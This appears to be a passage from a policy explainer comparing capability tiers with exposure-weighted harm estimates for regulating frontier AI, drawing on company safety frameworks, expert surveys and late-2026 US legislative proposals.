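| Yearly chance of serious harm without defences | 2% | 1% |
| Share of that harm that defences fail to stop | 20% | 50% |
| Expected serious cases per year | 20 | 100 |
| Cost of each case | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Exposure-weighted score | $10 million | $100 million |

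A ranks above B by tier, but B's score is ten times A's. A regulator deciding where to send inspectors to reduce everyday harm would learn more from the score.

But the score leaves out catastrophes. Suppose A could also cause a disaster costing $100 billion, and B could not. A's score would then exceed B's if the yearly chance of that disaster were above about one in 1,100, but nobody can currently tell whether the chance is one in 500 or one in 50,000. Including catastrophes would therefore make the ranking depend on the least reliable number in the calculation, while excluding them would mean assuming they can't happen.

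The ranking also depends on the dollar value the regulator assigns to each harm. If it valued each of B's cases at $50,000 instead of $1 million, B's score would fall to $5 million and A would rank first again. In setting these values, the regulator decides how much a person's suffering counts compared with a company's loss, though a formula can make that choice look technical.

### Which method predicts harm best?

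Outside AI, Sri Lanka's success with hospital records is good evidence for looking beyond hazard bands. Control banding has had mixed results in workplaces. Including exposure can help, but someone still has to check the predictions against outcomes.

Anterola and colleagues did not test their estimates against later losses. Total cybercrime would be too crude a test, because the harm they estimate a public Mythos-level model would add, about 14 percent of the baseline, is far smaller than the uncertainty about the baseline itself. It would be more useful to track one kind of attack that is well recorded. For example, they predict that such a model would add about 12 percent to the damage from ransomware and similar break-ins at large companies. Insurance claims and records of ransom payments might show whether that was roughly right, although researchers would have to allow for changes in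 defences and in the number of criminals.

METR's reviews examined whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions. They did not measure how well Risk Reports predict harm. A year without a catastrophe would be little evidence of how well either Risk Reports or tiers predict it.

To compare the methods directly, developers would have to record each model's tier, an estimate of the harm it will cause, and its planned exposure before release. Researchers could later check which of these best matched the models' ranking by reported harm. Fraud, ordinary cyberattacks and harm to chatbot users could produce enough cases within a few years to show a difference. There have been almost no attacks with biological weapons to check the methods against, so for that risk the choice between them has to rest on how plausible their assumptions are.

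## When should a regulator rely on tiers?

Finding out which method predicts harm best would take years of records, and lawmakers are not going to wait. In early December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on advanced AI before the US Congress. Tiers are best suited to helping a regulator decide which models to examine, less suited to deciding which safeguards to require, and least suited to deciding which models to leave alone.

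### What tiers give a public authority

One benefit of tiers is legal certainty. Developers and regulators know the duties beforehand and mainly have to settle whether a model has crossed the line. By contrast, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were debating a "duty of care" in September, without tiers, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A developer couldn't escape such a duty by staying just below a line, and the duty could cover dangers that nobody had listed. But developers wouldn't know in advance which steps an official or a court would consider reasonable.

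Tiers give developers certainty only if the thresholds are published. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration had not released the text. Developers can't plan around thresholds they haven't seen, and outsiders can't check whether anyone applies them.

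Tiers also set in advance when to act. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that safety decisions become more ad hoc without preset thresholds, and that some protections take a long time to prepare. Anthropic says its own policy forced it to build better safeguards. This is plausible, because the company had its ASL-3 protections ready when it could not tell from tests which tier Claude Opus 4 belonged in. Still, Anthropic is judging its own policy, and nobody can observe what it would have built without one.

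A third benefit is a common language, which today's tiers only partly provide. Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the risk from all AI companies together, while most discussion concerns one company at a time. Suppose ten developers each keep the yearly chance of causing a catastrophe to one in 1,000. If the risks are independent, the combined chance is about 1 percent a year. A regulator could calculate this if every developer reported a likelihood, but "High" and "ASL-3" can't be added. OpenAI proposed on 30 November that developers share successive thresholds. This would make the labels comparable, but a regulator would still need likelihood estimates to calculate the total risk.

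### How tiers can mislead one

Regulators may treat a model in a low tier as safe when its developer has merely failed to find a danger. Collman, Rogero and Brewer make this criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI. They speak for themselves, not for the institute. They reviewed five company frameworks published by March 2025 and found that several treated a model's measured abilities as its actual abilities.

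They illustrate the problem by adding missing words to the companies' sentences. Anthropic had called its ASL-2 safeguards "appropriate for all of our current models", and they inserted "we believe". Google DeepMind had described its protections for models that "pose" severe risks, and they changed this to models that the company assesses to pose such risks. These edits would matter a great deal in a law, because if a duty begins only when a developer finds a dangerous ability, a developer that tests badly has fewer duties.

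Tiers can also draw attention away from dangers that are hard to measure. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic made no commitments about highly persuasive AI because it thought the capability was not yet understood well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that Anthropic would have had good reason to leave persuasion out if it had estimated the risk to be low, but not because the capability was poorly understood. A regulator whose staff focus on checking the listed thresholds could easily miss dangers that aren't listed.

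Supporters of tiers can answer that other laws already deal with fraud, discrimination and unsafe products. That is a good answer as long as those laws stay in force and somebody enforces them against AI companies. It fails if legislators exempt lower-tier models from other rules, or cut the budgets of agencies that handle everyday harm because a new AI office seems to be dealing with it.

In 2025, Caputo and colleagues called who sets the thresholds between tiers an important political question that governments had left to the companies. Legislators have since passed laws, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that legislation uses the companies' frameworks as a source and point of reference. Under a law that makes a company follow its own framework, a regulator can punish the company for breaking its commitments but not for making weak ones. The study's researchers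 scored 12 providers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from established practice in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A regulator could partly address the problem by using a similar test to decide whether a company's thresholds deserve any legal weight.

### Where experts and institutions stand

The broadest evidence of expert opinion comes from Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, to respond to 98 statements in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and authorities could enforce.

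Most of the experts favoured several kinds of threshold, each for a different decision. One might show that a model needs closer scrutiny, while others might show that it needs more safeguards or that the developer should pause. Some could depend on where people use a system or how independently it acts. The experts agreed that a company should disclose when a model crosses a threshold but disagreed about what else it should do.

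The survey's respondents disagreed about how many tiers there should be, and some doubted that thresholds suit AI at all. The survey may understate that doubt because, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, they never directly asked whether thresholds were appropriate. The survey also predates California's SB 53, Claude Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face break-in, any of which could have changed respondents' minds.

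The experts whom the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened in 2025 were more favourable to tiers, but wanted different ones. In their account of the meeting, Caputo and colleagues recommend basing tiers on the likelihood and severity of harm wherever researchers can estimate these. They suggest, for example, that a 1 percent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 percent chance unacceptable. Where such estimates would be too uncertain, they would use representative scenarios. A model that could bring about the whole harmful scenario would go in the top tier, and one that could bring about only part of it in a lower tier. They would use capability tiers only where scenarios don't work either.

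This order of preference would change what companies have to know. A developer can test what its model does, but it may know little about how many criminals want to use it or how well hospitals defend their computers. Caputo and colleagues therefore suggest that government AI institutes supply that information. They would also like regulators to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, but they think the benefits are still too hard to measure for a reliable comparison.

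The Frontier Model Forum calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and a better proxy for it than compute. It accepts that measuring capability alone may not account for how people will use a system. The Forum's members are large AI developers, who benefit from a scheme in which developers do most of the measuring, but Koessler and colleagues independently reached much the same conclusion.

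The Forum also describes a newer approach, using Meta's 2025 framework as its example. Meta lists outcomes it considers intolerable and scenarios that could lead to them, then tests whether its model could "uniquely" make a scenario possible. This ties the threshold more closely to harm, but the word "uniquely" creates a loophole. If five companies release models that give attackers the same help, each company can argue that its own model isn't unique because of the other four.

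Collman and colleagues would go much further than any of these groups. They want companies to estimate the total risk they create, including from dangers nobody has thought of, and to stop if it exceeds the expected benefit. They believe that building superintelligent AI with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, so they expect honest estimates to count against the companies. A probability for an unimagined danger would be little more than a guess, but publishing it could still be useful, because a company that privately assumes a risk of one in a million can now use the same language as one that assumes one in 50.

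Some of their criticism is out of date. They reviewed OpenAI's framework from December 2023, and its successor treats test results as a minimum estimate of a model's abilities. Anthropic now publishes overall ratings of several risks, though in words such as "low" rather than probabilities. Their complaint about unforeseen dangers remains fair, because a scheme built from a list of known threats has no obvious place for a threat that isn't on the list.

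Anthropic objects that capabilities don't fall into natural groups, and the evidence that most capabilities grow smoothly supports this. It also objects that fixed lists of controls are too rigid. That objection is reasonable, but a company also gains freedom when it replaces a fixed list with its own argument that a model is safe.

Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal AI law could help both consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state laws. He calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". A single national scale would make models easier to compare, but it would also remove a safeguard against error, because if Congress set a threshold too high, no state could set a lower one. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would override stronger state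 laws.

### What the late-2026 proposals would change

The most direct proposal for government tiers is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a three-part plan from November that names no author or organisation. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. They would include the standards institute NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies, and would have six months to publish levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners based inside the leading companies would then check whether each model's safeguards matched its risk.

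The plan takes its levels from two American precedents. The Department of Energy categorises a nuclear facility by how far serious harm could spread if its radioactive material escaped. Biosafety levels describe a laboratory's protections, and the right level depends on the microbe and what staff will do with it. Under the nuclear approach, an AI model would keep its level wherever it ran, but under the biosafety approach it could need one level of protection for isolated testing and another for public release. The biosafety approach would take more account of exposure, but the plan doesn't specify which approach to use or mention how many people use a model.

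The agencies would also test their levels against real incidents, which would be a clear improvement on thresholds based only on expert judgement. They could start with the Hugging Face break-in and check which level the draft scale would have given the two OpenAI models a week earlier. If that level were low, the threshold would be too high. The test is better at revealing a threshold that is too high than at confirming a good one, because a model without incidents may just be well protected. The plan also sets no timetable for revising the levels after they are first published.

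Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out a broader framework in October. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks "and other AI harms", so its scope includes everyday harm. Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, reports that it calls for mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers. Continuous testing would suit models that developers keep changing. But a bill that sets mandatory standards for frontier AI has to define which models count as frontier, so it would still need at least one threshold.

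The three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would all create a new regulator within the Commerce Department. They differ from one another, and from the unsigned plan, in how much they leave to companies.

| Proposal | What a model must meet | Who examines it | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside companies | Block a release; limit how fast capabilities grow |
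| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent verification organisations | Refuse approval |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Safeguards set for its hazard level | Federal examiners inside companies | Check safeguards; the plan states no power to block a release |

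When a model is tested matters as much as who tests it. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally as well as before release. A licence required only for release would not, by itself, have covered the unreleased research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

The SAFE AI Act would also let officials limit how fast a company's models improve. This would address a weakness of ordinary capability tiers, which show how capable a model is but not how soon the next one will follow. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. At the faster pace that METR measured, the length of task a model can finish would double about four times in that period. The commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model, however, would begin almost immediately.

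Anthropic has drafted a bill. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, it would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage were at stake, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. This threshold is based on the size of the harm, with figures close to those in California's law, and would leave nearly all everyday incidents to other laws. Anthropic would benefit from dealing with a single regulator, though one regulator could also build up more expertise than several small ones.

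Under California's SB 53, legislators decide which developers the law covers, while the large developers set their own capability thresholds. Neither test takes into account how many people use a model. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Marta Ziosi and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the state's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. If officials accept any framework a company publishes, the company can define its thresholds however it likes. Officials could learn much more by asking for the reasoning behind each threshold, even where they have no power to change it.

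Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) proposes that outside scrutiny increase with risk. Companies would test their own models, qualified third parties would assess them, and the government would have to test the most advanced ones before release. Microsoft also recommends wider checks on customers' identities, so the scheme would also account for exposure. The company sells AI and can afford such checks more easily than a small competitor, but compulsory government testing would apply to it too.

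Regulators outside the United States face the same choices. In Britain, the House of Commons committee report *Guardrails for growth* discusses how to define harms and acceptable risks, which a government needs to do before it can decide how cautious a threshold should be. In China, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), issued by the national standards committee TC260, sorts risks into those in the technology itself, those in its applications, and wider secondary effects, and has an appendix on how to grade them. The committee has issued a new version every year since 2024. Annual revision is easier for a standards committee than for a legislature, which is a good reason to leave the exact position of a threshold out of the law itself.

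### Using a tier to start an assessment

Several of these positions point to a hybrid design, in which crossing a threshold triggers a closer assessment but doesn't settle the outcome. The Frontier Model Forum already describes thresholds this way. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly starts with capability levels and an assessment of the inherent risk, then moves on to safeguards, the remaining risk, and a decision on whether to accept it. In a version run by a regulator, the company could still do the early testing, but the regulator would make the final decision for the most serious dangers.

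A second assessment can make matters worse if the regulator uses it carelessly. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a test flagged 45 of the 50 dangerous models and 95 harmless ones. Suppose a second, closer assessment of those 140 models is also right 90 percent of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the test's.

| | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models restricted | Total loss, if a miss counts as 50 false alarms |
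|---|---|---|---|
| Tier alone | 5 | 95 | 345 |
| Tier, then closer assessment | 9.5 | 9.5 | 484.5 |

The closer assessment removes 90 percent of the false alarms, but it also clears some of the dangerous models that the tier had caught. To reduce the total loss while still clearing 90 percent of the harmless models, it would have to miss fewer than about 4 percent of the dangerous ones it examined. The regulator should therefore keep safeguards in place during the assessment and remove them only on strong evidence. Even without such evidence, the assessment can help the regulator choose safeguards. For example, a model that is dangerous mainly when used by anonymous users may need identity checks more than tighter filters.

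The regulator also needs a way to find dangerous models that fall below the line. It could examine a random tenth of the models there. If only 5 of them were dangerous, the sample would have about a 41 percent chance of including at least one. If 20 were dangerous, the chance would be about 88 percent. The examiners would also have to recognise a dangerous model when they saw one. Even then, the sample would leave most of the dangerous models undiscovered, but it would probably reveal a badly placed line.

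Regulators should assess some models below the tier threshold without waiting for random selection to pick them. A regulator could require an assessment when a developer makes a model available for download, connects it to payment systems, or offers it to millions of children. A cluster of similar incident reports could also trigger an assessment. These triggers would account for exposure without combining it with capability in a single score.

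How far a regulator can rely on a tier alone depends on what the tier triggers. If reaching it means that a company must notify the government, keep records and allow outside testing, a mistake does little harm and the regulator can soon correct it. The tier alone is a weaker basis for banning a release, and a still weaker one for allowing anyone to download a model. It is also a poor basis for exempting a model from all scrutiny, unless the regulator has checked what models below the tier can do.

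How regulators should use tiers also depends on the type of danger. For cyberattacks and fraud, they can adjust the thresholds as reports of harm come in. For biological weapons, a capability tier may be the most practical trigger available, but regulators should set it cautiously because they are unlikely to learn of a mistake in time to correct it.
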